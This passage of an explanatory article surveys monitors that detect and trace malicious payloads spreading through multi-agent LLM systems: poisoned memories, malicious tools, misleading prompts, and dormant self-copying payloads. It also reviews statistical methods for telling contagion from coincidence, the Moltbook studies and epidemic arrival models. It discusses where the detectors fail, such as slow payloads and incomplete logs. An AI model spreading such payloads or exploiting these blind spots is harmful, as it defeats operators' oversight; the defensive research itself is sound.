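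Detection has three stages. A GNN reads only the agents' replies and gives each node a risk score. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, then starts from the three highest-scoring nodes and explores a fuller version of the graph, which also contains received messages, memory contents and tool outputs. At each step it either adds an adjacent node to the suspicious set or stops. Finally, GPT-4o-mini classifies each node in the set as harmful or not and identifies whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.

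Yan and colleagues trained the exploring model by reinforcement learning on simulated attacks, so they knew which nodes were truly contaminated. The reward for a suspicious set $H$ is

$$R(H) = \lambda_1\, F_1(H, Z) + \lambda_2 \sum_{v \in H}\big(p(v)-\gamma\big),$$

where $Z$ is the true set, $p(v)$ is the GNN's risk score for node $v$ and $\gamma$ is a fixed cost for each node added. The $F_1$ score combines precision, the share of selected nodes that are contaminated, with recall, the share of contaminated nodes selected. The second term discourages the model from adding low-risk nodes.

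The system treats harmful nodes with no harmful node upstream as sources. It repairs only these, for instance by cleaning a poisoned memory, and then reruns everything downstream. In one case with poisoned memories, the three nodes where the exploration started all belonged to honest agents that the attackers had influenced. The exploration still found every attacker, but it also flagged one innocent agent. Rerunning the affected steps is practical in a question-answering task, but it cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent.

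The tests used eight agents, three of them attackers, in the same four kinds of network. Yan and colleagues trained the exploring model only on random networks and used it unchanged on the others. Attack success under PropGuard ranged from 5.0 to 21.0 per cent across the 20 combinations of network and attack. When they reran the earlier detectors, attack success for malicious tools in random networks was 17.7 per cent under INFA-Guard, compared with 2.1 per cent in INFA-Guard's own paper, even though the undefended agents were less vulnerable in the rerun. Because results differed this much between two similar laboratory set-ups, operators have little reason to expect either figure to hold on a live system.

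### Learning what normal looks like

Labelled attacks are scarce, so some detectors learn only from clean runs and flag whatever deviates. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these. BlindGuard combines information about an agent, its neighbours and the whole group, and learns to separate normal behaviour from artificially corrupted versions of it. XG-Guard examines both whole sentences and single tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so it can show an investigator which words led to a flag.

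Both act after an agent has produced harmful output. SAIGuard checks a message before the recipient gets it. It adds the message to the recipient's node in a copy of the graph and runs a two-layer GNN to estimate how the message would affect the other agents. Because this step doesn't run a language model, it only roughly forecasts the effect on the agents' vectors and doesn't predict what the agents would write.

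A decoder then tries to reconstruct each agent's vector and a vector for the whole group. Because Shi and colleagues trained it only on clean runs, it should reconstruct normal states well and abnormal ones badly. The alarm threshold for the reconstruction error is

$$\tau = m + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD},$$

where $m$ is the median error in clean runs and MAD is the median distance of those errors from $m$. If $m$ is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19. For normally distributed errors this corresponds to three standard deviations, but a few extreme values affect it less.

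The software raises an alarm if the group's error or any single agent's error exceeds its threshold, so false alarms become more likely as agents are added. If errors were independent and normally distributed, checking eight agents would produce a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time, and checking 80 agents about 10 per cent. Real errors are probably correlated, so an operator should measure the false alarm rate on clean runs with the intended number of agents.

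In tests with eight agents and three attacks, SAIGuard had the lowest attack success. Averaged over chains, trees, stars and random networks, attack success was 5.4 per cent with SAIGuard, 16.5 with XG-Guard, 17.4 with G-Safeguard, 20.3 with BlindGuard and 34.6 without a defence. These agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but SAIGuard also had the lowest attack success with three other models and in groups of up to 80 agents. Most of its advantage came from attacks that poisoned agents' memories, which succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time with SAIGuard and about 39 per cent with the other three detectors. Misleading prompts succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time with SAIGuard, only slightly less often than with XG-Guard (9.1 per cent).

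Part of the difference comes from what happens after detection. SAIGuard replaces a malicious prompt with a harmless one before the agent acts on it, or discards a tampered message and asks the sender to rewrite it. The other detectors act only once the attack has produced output.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Shi and colleagues report how well the detector identified harmful messages. On poisoned memories, its precision was 98.4 per cent and its recall 99.0 per cent. If three in eight test messages were harmful, matching the three attacks among eight agents, the false-alarm rate works out at about 1 per cent. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, only about 9 per cent of the messages the same detector flagged would be harmful.

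### Structural warning signs before harmful content

The shape of the graph may change before any message looks harmful. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic–Geometric Co-evolution*, measure this with Ollivier–Ricci curvature. For an edge from agent $i$ to agent $j$, let $d$ be the length of the shortest path between them. Each agent divides its output among its readers in certain shares, and $W_1$ is the least total movement along edges that would turn $i$'s shares into $j$'s. The curvature of the edge is then

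$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{W_1}{d}.$$

An edge has positive curvature when the two agents it connects write to mostly the same readers, as in an echo chamber, and negative curvature when it is a bottleneck between different parts of the network.

In the six-agent network, A sends 80 per cent of its messages to B and 20 per cent to C, while B sends half to C and half to D. Turning A's distribution into B's leaves the 20 per cent at C in place and moves the 80 per cent at B one step, so $W_1$ is 0.8 and the curvature of the edge from A to B is 0.2. D sends all its messages to F, which is two steps from C and one from D, so for the edge from B to D, $W_1$ is 1.5 and the curvature is −0.5. Luo and colleagues weight the edges by the similarity of the agents' messages instead of by message counts, but otherwise calculate curvature the same way.

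Their detector learns from normal runs to predict vector representations of the agents' next messages and the next curvature of each edge. It raises an alarm when the combined prediction error is unusually large. The researchers simulated groups of 12 to 15 agents and collected about 2,000 normal and 2,000 risky runs. Some failures came from planted attacks and others from ordinary stresses such as short memory and delayed replies.

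In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen risky run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Lead time is the number of rounds between the first alarm and the first openly harmful message.

| Detector | AUROC, attacks | AUROC, natural failures | Lead time, attacks | Lead time, natural failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
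| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| GNN without curvature | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Text and curvature combined | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

The combined detector did best on every measure. Its AUROC for attacks dropped to 0.75 without curvature and to 0.79 without the text. During periods of healthy but very close collaboration, the curvature-only detector raised false alarms 32 per cent of the time and the combined one 7 per cent. Even 7 per cent is high for continuous monitoring. At that rate, a healthy group would have a 77 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent periods.

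The lead times are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues ignore alarms raised before they introduce the risk, so a detector that constantly raised an alarm would get the longest possible lead time. They also state that the natural failures contained no openly harmful messages, so it is unclear what event the lead times in the last column are measured to. They designed the attacks to look harmless at first, which puts a text-only detector at a disadvantage.

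### Whether the graph adds anything

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that it does, but the comparison that Yan and colleagues made with Qwen3Guard is less favourable. Qwen3Guard is a language model that judges content piece by piece, without the graph. These are the attack success rates in random networks:

| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
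| Common-sense questions | 44.7% | 25.3% | 27.3% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| General knowledge | 44.3% | 22.0% | 18.7% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Mathematics | 26.7% | 15.3% | 26.0% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| Malicious tools | 48.3% | 19.7% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

Qwen3Guard did better than G-Safeguard in three of the five settings and better than INFA-Guard in two. Many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The paper's task-level scores are nearly all multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 60 tasks per setting, and with that many tasks, chance alone can move a score near 80 per cent by about ten points in either direction. The table does show that a simple graph detector is not reliably better than a good detector that reads single messages.

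PropGuard leads by more, but it also uses more evidence and a different repair step. To isolate the value of following edges, Yan and colleagues changed only how the system chose suspicious nodes. Against malicious tools, attack success was 24.0 per cent when the system took the highest-scoring nodes, 27.3 per cent when it worked outwards from the starting nodes and added every neighbour, and 7.3 per cent when the trained model chose which edges to follow. Following every edge was no better than ignoring edges when choosing nodes, though the scores came from a GNN, which already uses edges.

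In the SAIGuard ablation, Shi and colleagues removed the simulated spread over the graph. Precision on poisoned memories fell from 98.4 to 95.2 per cent, and recall fell from 99.0 to 96.7 per cent. The full detector missed about a third as many harmful messages as the reduced version and raised about a third as many false alarms.

An operator can run a similar check on any trained detector by scoring the same labelled runs twice, once with the real edges and once with the edges shuffled among the agents. If accuracy barely changes, the detector is relying on the text, and a message filter would probably work as well with less data.

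### Small graphs, known attacks and full visibility

Where the researchers state a size, the main tests use 8 to 15 agents. In the eight-agent tests, more than a third of the agents are attackers, whereas an operator would usually be looking for a few infected agents among hundreds. The tests with 50 or 80 agents show that some of these detectors run on larger groups, but they don't measure how many false alarms the detectors raise when infection is rare.

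In most of the tasks, agents discuss a question for only about three rounds, and they count as infected if they end up with the attacker's answer or use the attacker's tool. But a payload that instructs agents to copy it into their memory files and then stays dormant for days may not change their answers, and a feature based on the difference between consecutive messages would not register it.

The labels come from attacks that the researchers planted. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relying on synthetic training data and known labels could be a problem where labels are scarce. SAIGuard doesn't need examples of attacks, but it does need runs known to be clean. If a slow-moving payload were already in those runs, the detector would learn to treat it as normal. Changing the language model or task could also make harmless work look abnormal.

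All of these detectors also assume access to every agent's messages and a complete record of who wrote to whom. PropGuard needs memory contents and tool outputs too. When Yan and colleagues limited it to the agents' replies, attack success with malicious tools rose from 7.3 to 23.0 per cent. An operator who logs only replies might see a similar increase. In INFA-Guard, a missing edge can cause an agent to be wrongly cleared. If the logs omit E's reads from C, the software finds no path between E and any attacker, and may treat E as a false positive.

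## Telling spread from coincidence

The edge weights and trained detectors described so far treat resemblance between connected agents as a sign that one influenced the other. But the agents may have been alike before contact, and may have come into contact because of it, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Or the same outside cause may have acted on both.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difference between spread and coincidence with Ian, whose friend Joey jumps off a bridge. Ian may jump because he is following Joey's example. He may jump because both of them seek thrills, which is why they became friends. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. Restraining Joey would hold Ian back only if Joey influences him. Similarly, cutting the edge from agent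 A to agent B protects B only if A influences B. If both took an instruction from the same web page, the operator should block the page instead.

### Why agents make this harder than people do

Unlike people, two agents may run on identical model weights, so when given similar tasks they may coin the same phrase or make the same mistake without ever exchanging a message. A shared system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives an agent) has the same effect. Agents that share a prompt also tend to be in contact, because operators often give a whole team one prompt and let its members read each other's output. The interaction graph is then densest among agents that would have behaved alike even without contact.

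Timing can also make coincidence look like spread. When a provider updates a model, every agent that runs on it may change at about the same moment. Agents that start in one batch, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, reach the same stage of their work together. Suppose an update at noon makes agents sign their notes, and each agent starts doing so when it next wakes. If one agent wakes at 12:05 and another wakes at 12:10 and reads the first agent's notes, the first appears to have passed the habit to the second.

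One person may also control many agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each. If an owner gives all their agents the same instruction, the result looks like an outbreak.

In other respects, agents are easier to study than people. Their operator can know their exact weights, their full prompts and often why two agents came into contact. The operator can also copy an agent and run it again.

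### Why observation alone cannot settle the matter

Shalizi and Thomas proved that hidden similarity and influence can produce the same observations. Let $X_i$ be the traits of agent $i$ that nobody recorded, $Y_i(t)$ its behaviour at time $t$, and $A_{ij}$ a variable that equals 1 if $i$ reads $j$. Even without any influence, these variables form a chain, in which each arrow runs from cause to effect:

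$$Y_j(t-1) \leftarrow X_j \rightarrow A_{ij} \leftarrow X_i \rightarrow Y_i(t).$$

Both agents' traits, $X_i$ and $X_j$, affect whether $i$ reads $j$. An investigator who looks only at connected pairs, where $A_{ij}=1$, can therefore learn something about $X_i$ from $X_j$. Since $j$'s past behaviour reflects $X_j$, that behaviour also predicts what $i$ will do next.

In an invented example, half of all agents have a prompt line, hidden from the investigator, that makes them write checklists on 60 per cent of days. The others write them on 10 per cent of days. Each agent reads one other, and 80 per cent of these links join agents of the same type. An agent that wrote a checklist yesterday has the line with probability $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$. Its reader then has the line with probability $0.86\times0.8+0.14\times0.2 \approx 0.71$ and writes a checklist today with probability 0.46. If the agent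 it reads wrote no checklist, that probability is 0.29. Exposure comes before the behaviour and seems to raise its rate by more than half, but nothing has spread. If the investigator could see the prompts and compare readers of the same type, the difference would vanish, because what an agent reads does not affect how often it writes checklists.

Neither controlling for each agent's earlier behaviour nor assuming that all the relationships are linear removes the problem. Shalizi and Thomas show that an investigator has to record either the traits that affect behaviour or those that affect who connects with whom. The operator can look up the rule if a scheduler assigns the contacts, but if agents choose what to read, their choices may depend on anything in their prompts or memory.

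One proposed way around this uses one-way ties, but it can fail if the individuals whom others look to differ systematically from the rest. If $i$ reads $j$ but $j$ does not read $i$, influence can run only from $j$ to $i$, so the test treats a stronger association in that direction as evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence 5,000 times. The association was stronger in the expected direction in about 77 per cent of runs, when a sound test would have given about 50. Systematic differences are likely among agents, since a widely read coordinator usually has a different role and prompt from its readers.

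### Matching, and what it leaves out

In *Distinguishing influence based contagion from homophily driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) tried to remove the effect of similarity from a study of the adoption of a mobile service among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. They used 46 personal and network characteristics to estimate each user's chance of having a contact who had already adopted the service. They then paired users who had such a contact with users who had none but whose estimated chance was about the same. They attributed any remaining difference in adoption within the pairs to influence.

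According to Aral and colleagues, earlier methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700 per cent compared with matching, and homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion. But matching can only balance recorded characteristics. If thrill-seekers both befriend each other and try new services, and no variable captures thrill-seeking, the estimate of influence still includes its effect. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* therefore treats the matched estimate as an upper bound on influence.

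Later work suggests that this leftover similarity can be large. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their earlier adoptions, then matched people on those preferences. This reduced the estimated influence significantly more than matching on observable characteristics or on the earlier adoptions themselves. An operator can similarly match agents on habits they took up before the suspected outbreak, as well as on model and prompt.

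### Testing a suspected outbreak

The easiest test is to check that each adoption followed an exposure. This excludes agents that adopted before they read anything from an infected agent. Frequent adoption without exposure suggests an outside cause or missing logs. Passing the test is only weak evidence of spread, because many of the checklist writers in the example above would pass it. The operator should also search shared prompts, skill files and web pages for the payload, since agents may have copied it from there rather than from each other.

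A shuffle test then estimates how often the observed pattern would arise if contacts made no difference. It keeps the graph and the adoption times but reassigns the times among agents at random. In an invented example, eight agents run on the same model, four in a batch started in the morning and four in a batch started in the afternoon. Each batch forms a chain in which every agent continually reads the one before it. All eight take up the same odd habit.

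| Morning batch | Adopted | Afternoon batch | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 09:10 | Agent 5 | 14:20 |
| Agent 2, reads 1 | 09:30 | Agent 6, reads 5 | 14:30 |
| Agent 3, reads 2 | 09:20 | Agent 7, reads 6 | 14:40 |
| Agent 4, reads 3 | 09:40 | Agent 8, reads 7 | 14:10 |

The investigator counts the edges on which the reader adopted within an hour after the writer. Four of the six qualify: 1→2, 3→4, 5→6 and 6→7. If the investigator shuffles the times among all eight agents, only 604 of the 40,320 orders, or 1.5 per cent, give a count of four or more. That would be good evidence of spread if every order could have happened, but nearly all of the 40,320 assign morning times to agents that had not yet started.

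Shuffling only within each batch leaves $24 \times 24 = 576$ orders, of which 166, or 29 per cent, give a count of four or more. So the two launches are enough to explain the pattern. If five edges had qualified, the share would have been 23 in 576, or 4 per cent, and influence would have been a more plausible explanation. With more agents there are too many orders to list, so a computer draws a few thousand at random.

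The agents in each group should share a model and a launch batch, and also a prompt and an owner if these are known. Even then, the test assumes that any agent in a group could have adopted the behaviour at any of the observed times. A scheduler that always woke agents 1 to 4 in that order would break this assumption, and could make every edge run from an earlier adopter to a later one without any influence between them. Narrow groups also weaken the test. If a payload reaches a whole batch through one broadcast, shuffling adoption times within the batch cannot distinguish the broadcast from an update.

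The operator can next compare each exposed agent with an unexposed one that has the same model, prompt, batch and kind of task, over the same hours. Suppose 14 of 40 exposed agents adopt the behaviour, and 6 of their 40 matches do. Influence could then account for about 8 of the 14 adoptions. This estimate would be too low if some of the matches had exposures that weren't logged, and probably too high if the exposed agents were alike in some way that the matching missed.

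Shalizi and Thomas also mention a comparison by Elwert and Christakis that uses a third party who is as similar but cannot exert influence. For AI agents, this could be a teammate with the same prompt whose messages never reach the agent being studied. If the agent's behaviour follows that teammate's as closely as it follows the behaviour of agents whose messages it reads, the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

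Only an experiment removes hidden similarity altogether. The operator could delay a random half of the messages on suspect edges for an hour, and compare adoption in that hour between readers that received their messages and readers still waiting. Because the delays are random, hidden traits differ between the two groups only by chance, and an update affects both equally. However, the test needs about 430 readers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 5 to 10 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A delayed message may also reach its reader through a third agent or a shared file, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

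If a message is too dangerous to deliver, the operator can restore two copies of the agent from the same saved state in a sandbox and show the message to only one. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the operator has to repeat this many times. The results show whether the message can change the agent's behaviour. To conclude that it did so in the outbreak, the operator still needs evidence that the agent read the message before adopting the behaviour.

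### Word matches on Moltbook

Researchers have so far had to study Moltbook without any such experiment. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that probably no payload had spread successfully there, but others have reported contagion. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents. They counted a cascade wherever at least two agents had used the same run of two to five words, treating the earliest post as the origin and ordering the others by time. This gave 10,323 cascades with about 8.6 million adoptions, or some 830 per cascade.

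This definition does not require a later author to have read an earlier one. Yee and Koh chose a minimum of two words to avoid matches on common pairs of function words, but a pair such as "of the" meets that minimum. Even a less common phrase would produce large cascades by chance. If one post in 1,000 contained it, it would appear in about 1,000 of a million posts, more than the average cascade.

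The study fitted two models of adoption, and they seem to disagree. The first is a logistic regression, which relates the probability $p$ that an agent adopts a phrase to its number of exposures $x$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.88 + 0.328x - 0.0074x^2.$$

The positive exposure term means that agents with more exposures were more likely to adopt. The equation gives a probability of adoption of 0.8 per cent with no exposures, 1.0 per cent with one and 8.8 per cent with ten, with a peak of 22 per cent at about 22 exposures. Each exposure up to about the thirteenth adds more to the probability than the one before, although Yee and Koh take the negative squared term as a sign of diminishing returns. Logistic curves bend upwards like this whenever adoption is rare, so the shape is not good evidence of reinforcement either.

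The second is a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event. At each moment, it includes only agents that have not yet adopted and estimates how their adoption rate depends on their exposures so far. The hazard ratio of 0.53 means that each further exposure is associated with a 47 per cent lower adoption rate. If this were the effect of influence, five exposures would cut the rate by 96 per cent. The logistic curve turns downwards after 22 exposures, but it falls that steeply only at about 65.

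Both results could arise without any influence. Agents that are active for longer see more posts and write more, so they have more chances to use any given phrase, which would make the exposure term positive. An agent that has seen a phrase many times without using it probably has little use for it, which would push the hazard ratio below 1. The models also used different data, since Yee and Koh fitted the Cox model to a random sample of 100 cascades. The very small p-values show that chance is unlikely to have produced the associations, but they don't separate influence from confounding, because with millions of records even a badly confounded association will have a very small p-value.

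The study reports no shuffled baseline, and nobody can use its archive to shuffle within models because it does not record which language model each agent ran on. A two-word match could help show influence only if the pair were as distinctive as the random codeword in *From Spark to Fire* and agents that had read the pair used it more than matched agents that had not.

Even long passages of identical text can appear without agents copying one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 356,389 posts on 9 February 2026, 96 per cent of that day's total, carried the standard text of a single token-trading scheme. Text matching would count these posts as an enormous cascade. Some agents may have copied others, but the same posts could also have appeared if owners who wanted the tokens had each told their agents to post the text.

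### Human steering

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people had prompted. Agents on Moltbook run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li therefore measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of 0.18, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but give 1.44. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

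Li then looked for the first author of each of six themes that had attracted wide attention, including claims of consciousness and the mock religion Crustafarianism. None began with an agent that posted regularly. The phrase "my human", which appeared in 17 per cent of posts before a security breach shut the platform down for 44 hours, came from SKILL.md, a file of instructions that the platform supplied to agents. The word-matching rule would count this phrase as a cascade, although the shared file explains its use.

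Common control can also look like very fast contagion. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's data, nearly all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A single script or a coordinated group of operators is the more likely cause, but an investigator who relied on time order alone might infer that the accounts were prompting one another.

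The timing measure is less secure than these examples. Li could not check it against posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, and relied mainly on the order in which agents returned after the shutdown. The paper gives conflicting accounts of that order. One passage says irregular agents returned first and made up 88 per cent of authors in the first six hours, while another says regular agents resumed before human operators did. An agent may also post irregularly because it reacts to what it reads, as an infected agent might. People who read about a theme in the news may prompt their own agents to join in. This is real influence, but a log of agent contacts would not show it because it travels through people.

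### Sentiment with shuffled replies

An agent presumably reads what it replies to, so replies at least establish contact. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, classified about 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Replies to negative content were negative 29.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled which reply went with which parent, the figure fell to 19.7 per cent, so the match between parent and reply accounts for about ten percentage points.

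That excess rules out chance, but influence may account for only part of it. The researchers shuffled replies across the whole platform, so a forum devoted to complaints would add to the excess even if its members ignored each other's tone. When they removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies to negative content fell from 29.7 to 23.5 per cent, so busy accounts matter a good deal. Shuffling replies within each forum, or comparing the same agent's replies to negative and neutral content, would come closer to isolating influence.

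In the MoltNet data, Feng and colleagues found conflict in 13.7 per cent of comments under hostile posts and 3.6 per cent of those under other posts, and called conflict contagious. But a contentious subject could have provoked both the hostile post and the conflict in the comments.

Negative tone showed little sign of lasting. The average sentiment of posts correlated with that of comments at 0.55 on the same day and 0.54 on the next, and Ben Chaabane and colleagues found no evidence that the next-day link was stronger. More than half of the replies to negative content were neutral. So even if tone passes from a post to its reply, it seems to fade quickly rather than become a habit that agents carry elsewhere.

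### Attraction or adaptation

Forums on Moltbook also developed their own ways of writing, which could mean that their members copy one another. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, measured how similar in meaning the posts within each of 42 forums were over 18 weeks. Similarity rose significantly in 12 forums and fell significantly in 8. When they subtracted the platform's average each week to exclude platform-wide changes such as model updates, the upward trend was significant in 21 forums. They also shuffled the dates of each forum's posts 1,000 times, and in 22 forums the real trend was steeper than in every shuffle.

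These checks show that the trends were local and unlikely to be due to chance. They cannot show that any agent changed, because a forum's average also shifts when agents join or leave. When Li and colleagues looked only at agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, none of the converging forums with enough such agents still showed significant convergence. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the forum they joined (0.47 on average) than to a randomly chosen other forum (0.34). The researchers conclude that forums attract agents that already write in a similar way and keep them for longer.

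The result for long-standing members is good evidence against slow adaptation. The result for newcomers is weaker, since an agent may read a forum and imitate it before first posting. The agent would then seem to have been similar on arrival, even though it had adapted within minutes. Public profiles explained only 5.6 per cent of the variation in newcomers' similarity, and the agents' system prompts, which might explain much more, are not in the data. An operator with access to an agent could test this directly by starting two copies from the same prompt, letting only one read the forum, and asking both to write a first post on the same subject.

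## Locating the wavefront and tracing it to its source

Once there is good evidence that a payload is passing between agents, the contact records can help the operator forecast which agents it will reach next and work out where it started. Forecasts are easier to check, because the operator can compare them with what happens an hour later, whereas often nobody can confirm where an outbreak began.

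### Ranking the agents at risk

Suppose A and B are infected in the six-agent network and the other four agents are clean. The wavefront then consists of three edges: A→C with two messages, and B→C and B→D with five each. E and F are not yet at risk because no agent they read is infected.

If each message has a 20 per cent chance of infecting its reader, C adopts the payload with probability $1-0.8^7 \approx 0.79$, compared with the 0.67 calculated earlier for D. If the 12 messages arrive in random order and at least one succeeds, C is infected before D with probability 7/12, or 58 per cent.

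The ranking also depends on how much each reader relies on each writer. In the weighting example, the base rate is 0.1, C's reliance on A and B is 0.5, and D's reliance on B is 0.9. These values give C a probability of 0.30 and D a probability of 0.38, so D ranks first. Under a threshold model with $T = 0.5$, C is next because both agents it reads are infected, while D stays uninfected until C adopts. When the models give different rankings, the operator should inspect both agents if possible. An operator with time for only one might choose C, because C is the only agent that E reads.

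### Effective distance

The wavefront covers only the next step. To rank agents further away, an operator could count hops, meaning the edges on the shortest path from the source. Hop counts ignore how busy each edge is, however, and they often produce ties. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The hidden geometry of complex, network-driven contagion phenomena*, replaced geographic distance with an effective distance based on traffic. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s outgoing contacts that go to $j$, the length of the edge from $i$ to $j$ is

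$$d_{ij} = 1-\ln P_{ij},$$

and the effective distance from $a$ to $b$ is the smallest total along any path:

$$D_{ab} = \min_{\text{paths}} \sum d_{ij}.$$

Shares along a path multiply, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The 1 adds a fixed amount for each step, so a path with many steps doesn't count as short just because its edges are busy.

A sends 80 per cent of its messages to B, so that edge has length $1-\ln 0.8 \approx 1.22$. The edge from A to C carries 20 per cent and has length 2.61. The payload could also reach C through B, but that path is longer, at $1.22+1.69 \approx 2.9$, so the direct edge gives the distance from A to C.

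| Agent | Hops from A | Shortest path by effective distance | Effective distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | A→B | 1.22 |
| C | 1 | A→C | 2.61 |
| D | 2 | A→B→D | 2.92 |
| E | 2 | A→C→E | 3.71 |
| F | 3 | A→B→D→F | 3.92 |

Hop counts leave B tied with C and D tied with E, while effective distance puts all five agents in order. Effective distance is less useful at the wavefront. Once A and B are infected, C and D are both 1.69 from the nearest infected agent, because the measure does not count the two extra messages that C reads from A. An operator can therefore use the edge weights to rank agents on the wavefront and effective distance to rank those beyond it.

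### Why arrival times fall roughly on a line

Iannelli and colleagues derived the formula from a model of travel between cities. Suppose that one infected person is in city $i$, infections there grow at rate $\beta$, and each person travels to city $j$ at rate $Q_{ij}$. The average wait until an infected traveller first reaches $j$ is

$$\langle h_j \rangle = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\beta}{Q_{ij}}-\gamma_e\right), \qquad \gamma_e \approx 0.577.$$

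If people leave every city at the same overall rate $\alpha$, then $Q_{ij} = \alpha P_{ij}$ and

$$\beta\langle h_j \rangle = \delta-\ln P_{ij}, \qquad \delta = \ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha}-\gamma_e.$$

If people also recover at rate $\mu$, $\beta-\mu$ replaces $\beta$. Brockmann and Helbing's formula is the special case $\delta = 1$, which requires infections to grow about five times as fast as people leave.

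The logarithm reflects the growth of infection inside the first city. If half as many of its travellers go to $j$, the first infected traveller arrives one doubling time later, rather than taking twice as long. Arrival time is then roughly effective distance divided by $\beta-\mu$, so plotting one against the other gives close to a straight line. Two dated infections at different distances are enough to fit a preliminary line and estimate arrival times for the rest of the network.

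The derivation fits a team of many agents better than a single agent, because infections can multiply within a team, while a single agent either has the payload or doesn't. If an infected agent writes to a reader at a steady rate, halving that rate doubles the average wait. On a network of single agents, effective distance therefore tends to understate the delay on rarely used edges.

It can still be a reasonable guide. Suppose the message counts in the example are hourly averages, messages arrive at random times, and each has a 20 per cent chance of infecting its reader. The last column gives the average arrival times from source A, calculated exactly. The third column gives a refinement that counts every route.

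| Agent | Effective distance | Random-walk distance | Average arrival (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 38 |
| C | 2.61 | 2.06 | 64 |
| D | 2.92 | 2.83 | 89 |
| E | 3.71 | 3.16 | 98 |
| F | 3.92 | 3.29 | 90 |

The correlation between effective distance and average arrival time is 0.94. A line through the first two agents predicts arrival at 70, 86 and 90 minutes for D, E and F. The prediction is 19 minutes too early for D and almost exact for F. Individual outbreaks vary much more than these averages, and only about 9 per cent of them follow the order that effective distance predicts, which is B, C, D, E, F.

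### Counting every route

Effective distance uses only the best path, although a payload may take any of several. Iannelli and colleagues therefore proposed a random-walk version. Imagine a walker who starts at $i$ and chooses each step according to the contact shares. If $H_{ij}(n)$ is the probability that the walker first reaches $j$ at step $n$, then

$$D^{\text{RW}}_{ij} = -\ln\sum_{n} e^{-n\delta}H_{ij}(n).$$

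With $\delta = 1$, the walker reaches C from A in one step with probability 0.2 and in two steps, through B, with probability 0.4. The distance is $-\ln(0.2e^{-1}+0.4e^{-2}) \approx 2.06$, compared with 2.61 for the direct path alone. In the six-agent example, this version raises the correlation with average arrival times from 0.94 to 0.98. Letting the walker revisit nodes makes the sum computable with ordinary matrix algebra, though it may seem unrealistic. Summing only the paths without revisits becomes infeasible in a large network.

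Iannelli and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated epidemic that began in São Paulo and spread through 3,865 airports. The correlation with arrival times was 0.96 for the shortest-path version and 0.99 for the random-walk version. The shortest-path version also overestimated arrival times, as expected of a measure that ignores alternative routes.

Neither version gets the order entirely right in the six-agent example. Both put F last, but on average the payload reaches F about eight minutes before it reaches E. F can get it from either D or E, while E can get it only from C.

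*Calculation of Epidemic Arrival Time Distributions using Branching processes* (Jamieson-Lane and Blasius, 2020) gives a more extreme case, a network in which an infection could reach one outer node through a single intermediate node and another outer node through any of 80. The average arrival times at the two outer nodes were the same, but effective distance put the second much further away because each of its 80 routes carried so little traffic. The infection also reached the second outer node earlier than the average intermediate node when travel was frequent, but later when travel was rare. Effective distance cannot reproduce this reversal because changing the overall rate of travel leaves each route's share of traffic unchanged.

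Jamieson-Lane and Blasius also compared predictions with the arrival of SARS in 2003 and H1N1 influenza in 2009. The two were correlated, but with more noise than earlier reports or their own model suggested, and they could not reproduce published results. High correlations in simulations are therefore a poor predictor of accuracy in a real outbreak.

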